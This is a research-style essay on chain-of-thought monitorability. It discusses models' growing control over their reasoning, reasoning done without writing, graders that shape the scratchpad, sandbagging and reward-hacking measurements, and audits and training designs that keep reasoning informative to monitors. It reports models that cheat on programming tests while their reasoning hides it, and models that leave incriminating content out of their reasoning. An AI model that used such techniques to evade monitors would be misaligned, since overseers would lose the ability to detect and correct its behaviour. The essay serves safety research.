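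Controllability may be low only because developers haven't trained for it. In research for the evaluation group METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested how much training it takes to raise the controllability score of four open-weight models. Each model first solved tasks with no instruction about its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian then edited the reasoning to obey an instruction. Some edits were mechanical, such as deleting every comma, and for others GPT-4.1 shortened or translated the text. Each model then trained on its own edited reasoning.

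Training on only 240 examples raised average controllability on CoT-Control from 2.9% to 8.8%. Most of the test's instructions differed from those used in training. When Nishimura-Gasparian excluded one that was very similar to a training instruction, the average gain fell only from 5.9 percentage points to 5.0.

A score of 8.8% is still low, but so few examples are unlikely to have taught the models a new skill, so they probably had some of this ability already. Developers are unlikely to train for it deliberately, but modest accidental pressure might bring it out. Nishimura-Gasparian hadn't yet tested whether the extra control made the models harder to monitor, or whether it carried over to agents that work over many turns.

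When a model controls what it writes in its reasoning, that reasoning can become less useful. CoT-Control includes an instruction to put "meow" between the words of the reasoning. The original gpt-oss-120b discussed doing this in its reasoning but never started. After the training, it followed the instruction but no longer reasoned coherently about the problem. A model that needs its scratchpad to solve a problem can't control its reasoning this way and still solve it, although leaving out one incriminating sentence would interfere much less.

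OpenAI's models have gained control without any known attempt to train it:

| Model | CoT controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The first three figures come from Nishimura-Gasparian, who notes that OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why the score had risen. The last two come from the news site Forkast. OpenAI may have changed the details of the test between the two sets, but the jump to GPT-6 Astra is too large to dismiss.

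Low controllability may never have been a general property of reasoning models. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before CoT-Control existed, and in October 2026 it still had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Cheng adds that even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's. The March result was therefore good news about the 13 models OpenAI tested, but weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

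### Two results on reinforcement learning

In November 2026 Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. They studied how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes, since both could make it harder to monitor. They found that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

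This claim and the March study's result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the March study, reinforcement learning reduced control in one small model, whereas Wang and colleagues say only that it *can* increase control.

The kind of training may account for the difference. The "RL-Zero" in the small model's name means that reinforcement learning started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but hadn't been taught to follow instructions. The training then rewarded right answers to maths problems, but not following an instruction about wording while working through a proof. If the model's reasoning also grew longer, that alone would have reduced its control.

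Commercial developers train on a much wider mix of tasks, many with detailed instructions. On these tasks, a model that considers what the user wants while it reasons will tend to earn more reward. It might then also learn to follow the user's wishes about the reasoning itself. Model-generated data could strengthen this tendency, as Nishimura-Gasparian's small set of edited examples did.

This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on maths alone and another on a mix of tasks with instructions, then compare their control at equal lengths of reasoning. If the first copy lost control and the second gained it, the choice of tasks would explain the conflict. If both lost control, the rise in commercial models would need another cause, such as the data that earlier models wrote.

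The answer matters for self-revision because a critique is a set of instructions. An agent that learns to follow critiques in its scratchpad as well as in its drafts might privately accept a critique's judgement that the calendar code is clear and complete, instead of checking it. A model with almost no control over its reasoning would be less likely to do so.

### Signs of weaker monitoring

In early 2026, reading a model's private reasoning could still help monitors a great deal. METR (2026) tested how often monitors caught agents secretly carrying out a side task. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, so the reasoning contained a great deal that the actions didn't reveal. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR could see only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often even without them.

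The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, later reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same tests, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

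The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated test, recent models more often went undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI tested omission using explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

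More control over what it writes lets a model treat its scratchpad more like an answer, which weakens the boundary between the two. Reasoning without writing is a different problem. It leaves the boundary in place, but both the scratchpad and the answer contain less evidence of the model's reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the ability to reason without writing rises steadily as base models get better at predicting text. Developers can't easily avoid this, since better prediction is the purpose of pretraining.

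Architecture can add to the problem. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat some of its internal computation before it writes the next token. Korbak and colleagues argued that long chains of reasoning must pass through text, but their argument depended on a fixed stack of layers, so it applies less well to such a model.

OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability for Astra, which is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter responses can't explain the whole decline.

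### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability with a score called g-mean², which it introduced in "Monitoring Monitorability", the research paper behind its 2025 evaluations. The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases that the monitor catches × share of other cases that it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Because the two rates are multiplied, a monitor can't score well by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing.

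*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) divides the tests into three types. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Process tests concern how the model reached its answer. Outcome-property tests concern the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly.

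In an intervention test, the model answers each problem 30 times with a change, such as an added hint, and 30 times without it. Suppose it gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint's effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it accounts for three-quarters (0.6 ÷ 0.8) of the hinted answers. The score takes this ratio into account because the model would probably have given the other quarter without the hint, in which case there would be no influence for its reasoning to reveal.

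Small samples can make a model look less monitorable than it is. When a hint has no real effect, the measured effect will still be positive about half the time by chance. OpenAI originally included all of those cases in the score, so a monitor could lose points for failing to find an influence that didn't exist.

This happened in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The score appeared to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run because the prompts meant to cause sandbagging had almost stopped working and many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, not because the model had learned to hide what it was doing.

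Guan and colleagues corrected this by splitting the samples. They use 60% to decide whether an effect is large enough to be credible and the other 40% to calculate the score. That leaves 18 samples with the hint and 18 without for the first step. If the behaviour appears in 4 of the 18 samples without the hint, it has to appear in at least 10 of the 18 with the hint for the problem to count. So few problems qualified after about 600 training steps that OpenAI did not report a sandbagging score for that part of the run.

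The correction removes one apparent sign of trouble, but the score still provides little evidence about revision loops. The tests Guan and colleagues name include maths problems, questions about scientific charts, impossible programming tasks and tools that sometimes fail. Some involve several steps because the model has to call a tool and read the result. The researchers describe no test in which an agent writes notes or a critique, loses its private reasoning, and continues from the text it wrote. A model could score well on all of these tests and still become less candid after rereading its own flattering review.

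Measured monitorability also depends on what evidence the monitor can use. Guan and colleagues' published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking come from a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. By that definition, a revealing notes file makes an agent easier to monitor even if its scratchpad reveals little. Mouseli and Moayedi's swapped-reasoning test was closer to a revision loop, since the agents reread their own replies, but it had no monitor.

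### Odd language and plain prose

Researchers also disagree about what the style of a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" in its chain of thought where they had no obvious meaning, and sometimes repeated them in long loops. Claude models reason in clear prose that reads much like their answers.

One explanation is that some pressure keeps the reasoning readable. On this view, reinforcement learning that rewards only results will gradually change how a model uses words, because the reward doesn't depend on readable reasoning. If a model still reasons in polite, tidy English after a lot of such training, something else has probably pushed it to. With Claude, that could be the accidental grading, habits inherited from earlier models, or training on the output that also affected the reasoning.

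The other explanation is that the difference is accidental. On this view, rewarding results only weakly constrains style, so a model can end up with almost any way of reasoning, depending on its starting examples and the details of its training. Claude may have started from clear examples, and something unusual may have happened to o3.

Supporters of the pressure explanation point to samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training. These contain far fewer repetitive loops, but the meanings of certain words still changed as reinforcement learning went on. Supporters also cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which received reinforcement learning without first imitating example solutions and often mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added examples and a reward for consistent language when training its successor, R1. Apollo Research later found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's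 GPT-5.3 Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

Supporters of the accident explanation reply that OpenAI's models are closely related, so their oddities may count as only one piece of evidence. Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models all reason in language much closer to ordinary English, and several are more capable than o3. Some reports of unreadable reasoning in R1 also look weaker now that one sceptic has repeated the tests through a different hosting company and found much clearer reasoning and more correct answers.

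o3's loops seem to have come mostly from safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning. This is a problem for both sides. Pressure on the reasoning made it harder to read in this case, so readable prose isn't a reliable sign of pressure. The loops were also the most striking example of odd language, but they don't show what reinforcement learning does by itself.

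The two explanations predict different results from a clean training run, in which no grader reads the reasoning and the model doesn't start from transcripts that earlier pressure may have shaped. If the pressure explanation is right, the language should drift in nearly every clean run, and drift further as training continues, so a Claude model trained this way should become harder to read. If the accident explanation is right, the language should drift in some clean runs and stay plain in others, depending largely on the starting examples.

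Studying released models can't settle the question, because developers rarely disclose everything that shaped the reasoning. Those who favour the pressure explanation can attribute a readable scratchpad to undisclosed training, while those who favour accident can attribute an unreadable one to a faulty setup. A controlled experiment would take several copies of one base model, train some on plainly written examples and others on none, and then give them all the same long reinforcement learning on results. In a further set of copies, a grader would read the reasoning and reward a helpful tone. It would be strong evidence for pressure if the copies trained on plain examples still drifted away from plain writing and only the graded copies stayed readable.

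Researchers would have to measure changes in what words mean as well as strange vocabulary. A monitor will notice a nonsense word, but it may misread a familiar word that the model now uses in a new way. Researchers could test for this by asking the same reader, at each stage of training, to predict the model's next action from its reasoning.

Even if pressure explains Claude's style, a similar style in reasoning and output doesn't mean the model can control both equally well, as the drop in control with Claude Opus 4.8 suggests.

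## What should a monitoring design assume about text the model rereads?

Whether the software labels a passage as private reasoning or visible output doesn't settle how far a monitor can trust it. A notes file that no grader opens may be more candid than a scratchpad that a grader has read by mistake, and a graded critique can shape the private reasoning that follows it. It is more useful to ask three questions about each kind of text:

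1. Does a grader read it? Training can then reward the way it sounds.
2. Does it affect anything that a grader reads? Training can then reward whatever in it leads to a good score, whether that is care or a way of exploiting the grader.
3. Does the model read it again? Its wording can then influence later reasoning without any training.

The answers depend on how the developer has set up training. For example, a coding agent might have two graders. One runs tests on the finished code, and the other is a language model that reads the agent's messages, commits and final report. The software removes the agent's private reasoning from the record before either grader sees it, and the agent keeps its notes in a folder that neither grader can open. The weights in the last column are judgements, since nobody has measured them side by side.

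| Text | Grader reads it? | Affects graded work? | Model rereads it? | Weight as candid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | No | Yes | Until compaction | High on tasks that need written reasoning |
| Notes file | No | Yes, if the agent uses it | Yes | Fairly high on the state of the work, lower on motives |
| Compaction summary | No | Yes | Yes, in place of the history | Fairly high for what it includes, low for what it omits |
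| Critique in a message | Yes | Yes | Yes | High for faults it admits, low for reassurance |
| Code and commands | Yes | They are the graded work | Usually | High on what the agent did, low on why |
| Commit message and final report | Yes | They are part of the graded work | Sometimes | High for faults they admit, low for reassurance |

The notes file ranks well here because an agent that records a false list of bugs will waste its next turn. Rewards on the finished code therefore favour accurate notes, but they don't favour recording the agent's motives. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates monitoring for process (the steps a model took) from monitoring for influence (why it gave an answer). Working notes should help more with process than with influence.

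When a text is graded, the absence of an admission loses more value as evidence than an admission does. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs, and an apparent admission appears in 80% of the cheating runs and 2% of the honest ones. An apparent admission then implies an 82% chance of cheating, and the absence of one implies a 2% chance. If grading makes these apparent admissions eight times rarer in both kinds of run, finding one still implies an 82% chance of cheating, but finding none now implies 9%, barely below the original 10%. A monitor can therefore flag incriminating text wherever it appears, but it shouldn't lower its estimate of cheating much because a graded text looks clean.

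Rereading also means that two texts may not be independent. If the agent reads in a critique that the calendar code is complete and repeats this in its next private reasoning, the monitor has one judgement in two places. Private reasoning deserves more weight when it adds new evidence, such as a test of two bookings that meet at midnight.

### Keeping graders blind to the reasoning

Deleting the thinking block before a grader sees the response takes almost no computation, but the grader then can't distinguish a right answer reached by luck from one reached by sound argument. The main evidence for deleting the block is OpenAI's experiment with penalising incriminating thoughts.

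Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning without reading it. They often penalise long responses to save computation, and the penalty usually counts the scratchpad. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured the effect with OpenAI's g-mean² score. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), no model trained for brevity fell more than 0.08 below its original score, even though some wrote 70% less. On medical questions with cues meant to trigger cognitive biases, most models lost 0.1 or less, and the larger losses occurred under heavy compression. A moderate length penalty therefore looks tolerable, at least for detecting the influence of a hint.

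Giving the reasoning tokens no training signal at all would remove the signal that can teach a model to hide a doubt, but that same signal also teaches it to think. Suppose careful reasoning about midnight leads to working code 80% of the time, careless reasoning does so 40% of the time, and the model starts out equally likely to do either. Ordinary training makes careful reasoning more common, so the success rate climbs from 60% towards 80%. Without a signal on the reasoning tokens, the model can still learn to write better code after whatever reasoning it produces, but nothing directly reinforces the careful reasoning. Because the reward is a single number, the update can't separate credit for useful thoughts from credit for thoughts that merely please the grader.

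### Leaving critiques and notes ungraded

A developer can apply the same filter to working critiques and notes, so that graders see only the finished code and the report to the user. In the earlier calendar example, this made training favour the frank critique. SCoRe and ThinkTwice show that models can learn to revise this way. Both methods reward answers rather than the wording of reviews, but neither study measured whether the reviews stayed candid.

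A developer who leaves critiques ungraded gives up a way to train honest self-assessment. DeepSeek's proof-writing model learned to admit flaws because a verifier graded its self-evaluations. Whether grading is the better policy depends on the grader. Grading may make critiques more honest if the grader can check them against the facts, but a grader that responds mostly to tone will make them more pleasant.

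As a compromise, the agent could write two documents: a working review that no grader reads, and a report to the user that a grader checks against the record, for example by confirming that the report mentions every failed test. This takes more tokens, and it only works if the agent keeps the two separate. Redwood Research was concerned that Claude sometimes does its thinking in the output, where a filter on the working file wouldn't help. A developer could search for such episodes and leave them out of training, but this would lose some data and might favour episodes in which the search missed the thinking.

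### Giving the judge a different context

The essay experiment suggested that an author and a judge can drift together when they share a history, and models rate their own code more accurately in a new conversation. The simplest remedy is to give the judge the task and the current draft, but none of the discussion that produced the draft.

A judge without the history may lack information it needs. If the user asked in an earlier message for back-to-back bookings to stay separate, a judge that never saw that message will report correct code as a bug. The software can pass on the user's requirements and leave out the author's remarks, but somebody has to decide how to separate the two. Each fresh judgement also requires processing the draft again, and this computation adds up over many rounds.

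A monitor could use the same idea by first assessing the agent's actions alone and recording a verdict, then reading the agent's explanation and assessing the run again. If suspicion drops sharply only because of a graded explanation, the case deserves a closer look. This method doubles the number of calls to the monitor and lacks the experimental support that fresh judges have.

Giving the judge a separate context from the writing model reduces drift within a run. But if the judge's score sets the reward, training will still teach the writing model to produce text that the judge scores highly.

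### Keeping reasoning so that notes matter less

If the software keeps a model's private reasoning between turns, the model has to put less of that reasoning in visible notes. The rule for what to keep is outside the model, so a developer can change it without retraining.

The effect of keeping earlier reasoning in context varies with the task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that it raised the scores of reasoning models by about 2–5% on multi-turn tool use, but that the reasoning can take up most of the context window. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversation over 2,613 additional episodes with its reasoning kept. Average scores fell in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate to charity, and rose only in bargaining, from 0.51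 to 0.57. The declines may have occurred because a private plan made early in a conversation is a poor guide once the other person has replied, although the scores alone can't confirm that explanation.

Costs are just as hard to predict. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents whose private reasoning the software kept with agents whose private reasoning it dropped, and which policy was cheaper depended on the setup. Visible thoughts remained in the history under both policies. In one set of runs, earlier visible thoughts appeared in 115 of 157 requests to the model (about 73%) when the software kept private reasoning and in 76 of 106 (about 72%) when it dropped it. These figures count requests and don't measure how much of the thinking was private and how much was visible.

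Retention also changes how much new reasoning a monitor sees. In the locked-file experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi found that Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the software deleted its earlier reasoning, but only about 3,600 when the software kept everything. Presumably it didn't need to work out again what it could reread. A monitor that reads only the latest turn would therefore miss much of the reasoning behind the model's action, so it should read the retained reasoning too.

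Deleting a model's past reasoning from its history to save tokens could leave a monitor with almost nothing to read. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote its reasoning as plain text before each command. After post-training, it wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns when its history showed only commands, compared with 13% when the history included its reasoning. The model seemed to copy the pattern of its own past turns.

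### One model to think and another to present

In the designs so far, the same weights write both the private reasoning and the public answer. A developer could instead train a thinker, which works on the problem in private, and a presenter, which turns the result into an answer. Users would see polite prose, and training for politeness would change only the presenter's weights.

Giving the thinker and the presenter separate weights doesn't protect the reasoning unless they also have separate rewards. In the calendar example where a grader marked down caveats, the gradient on doubtful reasoning was −0.1, and a thinker trained on the presenter's score would have the same gradient. If the thinker is trained only on test results, and the code passes equally often whether or not the reasoning expresses doubt, the gradient is 0.

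Code divides fairly naturally between the two models, since tests can train the thinker and readers can train the presenter. For an essay or advice to a patient, much of the quality depends on the wording, so the score can't be cleanly divided between them. Long called this the main difficulty in training, because it is hard to tell which model is responsible when an answer is right or wrong. Long also pointed out that running the pair would be less efficient, since the software has to switch models whenever the text moves between thinking and answering. A footnote to the same discussion mentions an experiment in which penalising a phrase in the output also removed it from the reasoning, and training two separate models helped. The footnote gives no figures, so the evidence for this design is thin.

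*Beyond Training* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as already showing customers summaries of the model's reasoning. Because the summaries are presentable, the developer has less reason to make the raw reasoning presentable too. But they don't protect the reasoning from the effects of rewarding the answer, because the same model still writes both.

A revision loop can also undo the separation between thinker and presenter. If the presenter writes the critique and the thinker rereads it before revising, text shaped by the tone grader returns to the thinker's input. To prevent this, the thinker would have to keep its own working reviews, and the presenter's text would go only to the user. The monitor should read both models' text, since a presenter trained to please may leave out a risk that the thinker recorded.

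### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Instead of shielding the reasoning from every reward, a developer could add Bakker and Anwar's reward for reasoning that helps to predict the output. For each task x, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

rewardᵢ = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × log[ P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) ÷ average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all k ]

The fraction compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning sampled for that task. Suppose one of four attempts at the calendar function special-cases the tests, and its reasoning announces that plan. If the model gives that code a probability of 0.8 after this reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three pieces, the average is 0.275 and the logarithm is about 1.07. If the reasoning is so generic that the code is equally likely after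 all four, the logarithm is 0. (Real programs have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.)

Two additions keep the model from earning the reward for informative reasoning in unhelpful ways. Within each group, the method caps the reward at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs it produces after a given piece of reasoning, because the model could otherwise make its reasoning "informative" by giving ordinary words private meanings. The reward applies only to the reasoning tokens, and the penalty applies only to the output tokens.

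In one experiment, Bakker and Anwar began with a small Qwen model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on programming problems without revealing this in its reasoning. The table shows the results on problems held back from training.

| Model | Cheated | Passed all the tests | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| With the reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
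| With the reward and the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The g-mean² is about 0.44 without the penalty and 0.36 with it, so the reasons to use the penalty are the working code and the low rate of false alarms. With the penalty, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less. Bakker and Anwar call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which the model cheats as before but its reasoning shows the cheating. To find the source of the change, they gave the original cheating model the retrained model's reasoning and had it write the code. It passed all the tests 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The training had mostly changed the model's reasoning, which led to better code.

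The method also restored some of the monitorability lost in training for brevity. That training had lowered gpt-oss-120b's monitorability on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, as rated by another model. The new reward recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths it recovered only 24% of the loss. The models didn't gain any clear ability to control their reasoning on request, which had been a reasonable worry about training them on that reasoning.

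The main drawback is longer reasoning. On ethical questions, gpt-oss-20b's average reasoning grew from 33 to 61 sentences, and from 35 to 78 when a cue favoured one answer. Longer reasoning takes more compute to produce and fills the context window sooner, which makes it harder to keep from turn to turn.

The method is also an exception to the policy of ungraded reasoning. A program computes a reward from the reasoning, so the designer of a monitor can no longer assume that nothing rewards the reasoning's contents, and has to assume that this reward favours candour. Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that they tested mostly models deliberately made hard to monitor, and that later training might undo the gains. They didn't test agents that reread their own critiques. A developer of such an agent would have to choose which output the reasoning should predict. The final code would probably be a better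 target than the critique, because reasoning could predict a soft critique very well without mentioning the midnight bug.

### Auditing what graders receive

These safeguards all depend on the software doing what the developer intended. Redwood Research suggests two audits that would probably have found the larger of the faults at Anthropic.

In one, a person reads random samples of the exact text that graders receive and looks for reasoning that shouldn't be there. If a fault affects a share f of episodes, the chance that n samples include at least one case is

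1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include a case | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as with Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Opus 4.6's earlier fault affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so someone reading samples at random would have needed at least 30,000 to be reasonably sure of finding it. Redwood suggests sampling more heavily from influential parts of training, such as the end. If a fault affected 0.01% of samples overall and all of them fell in the last 1% of the run, it would affect 1% of the samples there, and reading 299 from that part would give a 95% chance of finding it. Faults also tend to come from particular training tasks, so reading a few samples from every task should work better than reading the same number chosen at random from the whole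 pool.

The arithmetic holds only if the reader recognises the fault, and Redwood notes that the reader has to know to look for exposed reasoning. Software can check far more samples by searching each grader's input for passages copied from the scratchpad, but a simple search would miss a compaction summary that restates the reasoning in new words.

The other audit changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the grader is responding to the reasoning. This measures the pressure on the reasoning directly, whereas reading samples shows that the grader was exposed to the reasoning, which may not have affected the score.

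Small effects take many comparisons to detect. If a grader's scores for the same episode have a standard deviation of about one point out of ten, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. In one of Redwood Research's hypothetical graders, the reasoning changes the score by one point in 1% of cases. If that change is always downwards, it lowers the average by 0.01, and it takes about 80,000 pairs of scores for a difference that small to be two standard errors from zero.

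Choosing which edits to test helps an auditor a great deal. Another of Redwood's hypothetical graders penalizes statements about wanting power, which random comparisons would rarely include. If the auditor adds such a statement to 100 ordinary episodes, that gives 100 tests of the grader's reaction, and even a one-point penalty would be obvious. But the auditor has to guess which statements affect the grade.

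A developer can use the same method to test a critique or a notes file. They can change a critique's tone while keeping the later code fixed to see whether the grader rewards the tone. They can also change the critique and let the agent continue to see whether the change affects the graded work, much as Mouseli and Moayedi did when they swapped an agent's private reasoning. These experiments answer the first two of the three questions, and logging what returns to the model's input answers the third.

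Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most faulty training tasks before use would take a couple of person-weeks, which is a small cost compared with that of a frontier training run. Developers also need to check that the monitor is on. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the unsanctioned agent activity if it had been running during an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

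### Comparing training runs

Neither audit can detect indirect pressure. When the graders are properly blind, their inputs contain no reasoning, and editing the reasoning in a finished episode doesn't change the score. Indirect pressure affects the trained model, so a developer has to look for the effect there.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* does this with pairs of training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward on the output. In each pair, one reward matched the instructions and the other contradicted them:

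- The model had to keep its answer within a word limit, but the faulty reward paid only for longer answers.
- It had to compare two responses that people liked equally, but the faulty reward paid for favouring the one from a Gemini model.
- It had to solve programming problems, but the faulty reward paid only for programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

Across three open-weight models, the copies trained on the faulty reward exploited it 87% of the time on average, while the copies trained on the correct reward produced the same kind of output 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploiting responses. Its average score on a version of g-mean² was 0.13, lower than a coin flip would score. In their reasoning, the models mostly still discussed the task as the instructions described it.

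Both of Redwood's audits would have passed these runs, since the reward depended only on the instructions and the output. Comparing the reasoning before and after training might also have found little wrong. The reasoning lost its value largely because the behaviour had diverged from it. This doesn't require concealment, since a model may learn to write long answers out of habit, without a plan it could have written down.

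The faulty rewards were unusually blunt, and real ones will mostly agree with the instructions. Google DeepMind also got a different result in a small comparison, where a model kept writing about cheating when only its output earned reward. Hiding the reasoning from graders seems to preserve candour in some cases but not others, and it would help to know how those cases differ.

Developers cannot fully remove the cause by improving graders, because they cannot make every grader perfect. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper on coding agents, reports that agents found more complex and less visible hacks as training increased, and suggests that manual checking may not keep up. The paired-run study therefore tested a way to repair the reasoning while leaving the faulty rewards in place. The researchers showed a language model a range of responses with their rewards and had it guess what the reward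 favoured. They kept the guess that most raised an untrained model's reward when added to its instructions, and included it in the instructions during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, because the models began to write about the rewarded behaviour. They still did what the faulty rewards encouraged, but a monitor was more likely to detect it.

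A useful comparison for a revision loop would need three runs. In the first, graders would score only the finished code. In the second, they would also score the tone of a critique that the agent rereads before revising. In the third, they would score the tone of a similar message that the agent writes after revising and never rereads. If private reasoning became less informative only when the agent reread the graded text, rereading would be the likely cause. If it became equally uninformative in both runs where tone was graded, shared weights would be a better explanation.

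Each version would need several repeats. In the paired runs on programming, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.27 on the monitorability measure, with a spread of 0.27 across three repeats. Developers won't repeat a frontier training run that often, so they would have to use smaller models or rerun short stretches of training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant. A small model may separate its channels less sharply than a large one, which limits how much developers can infer about the large one from its results.

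Outsiders can't do most of this work, because it requires access to raw reasoning, grader inputs and training details. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading US developers reports all five indicators they propose for tracking monitorability, although each has been reported by at least one developer. They recommend repeating their review with deeper access, through evaluators working inside the companies or an independent verification body.
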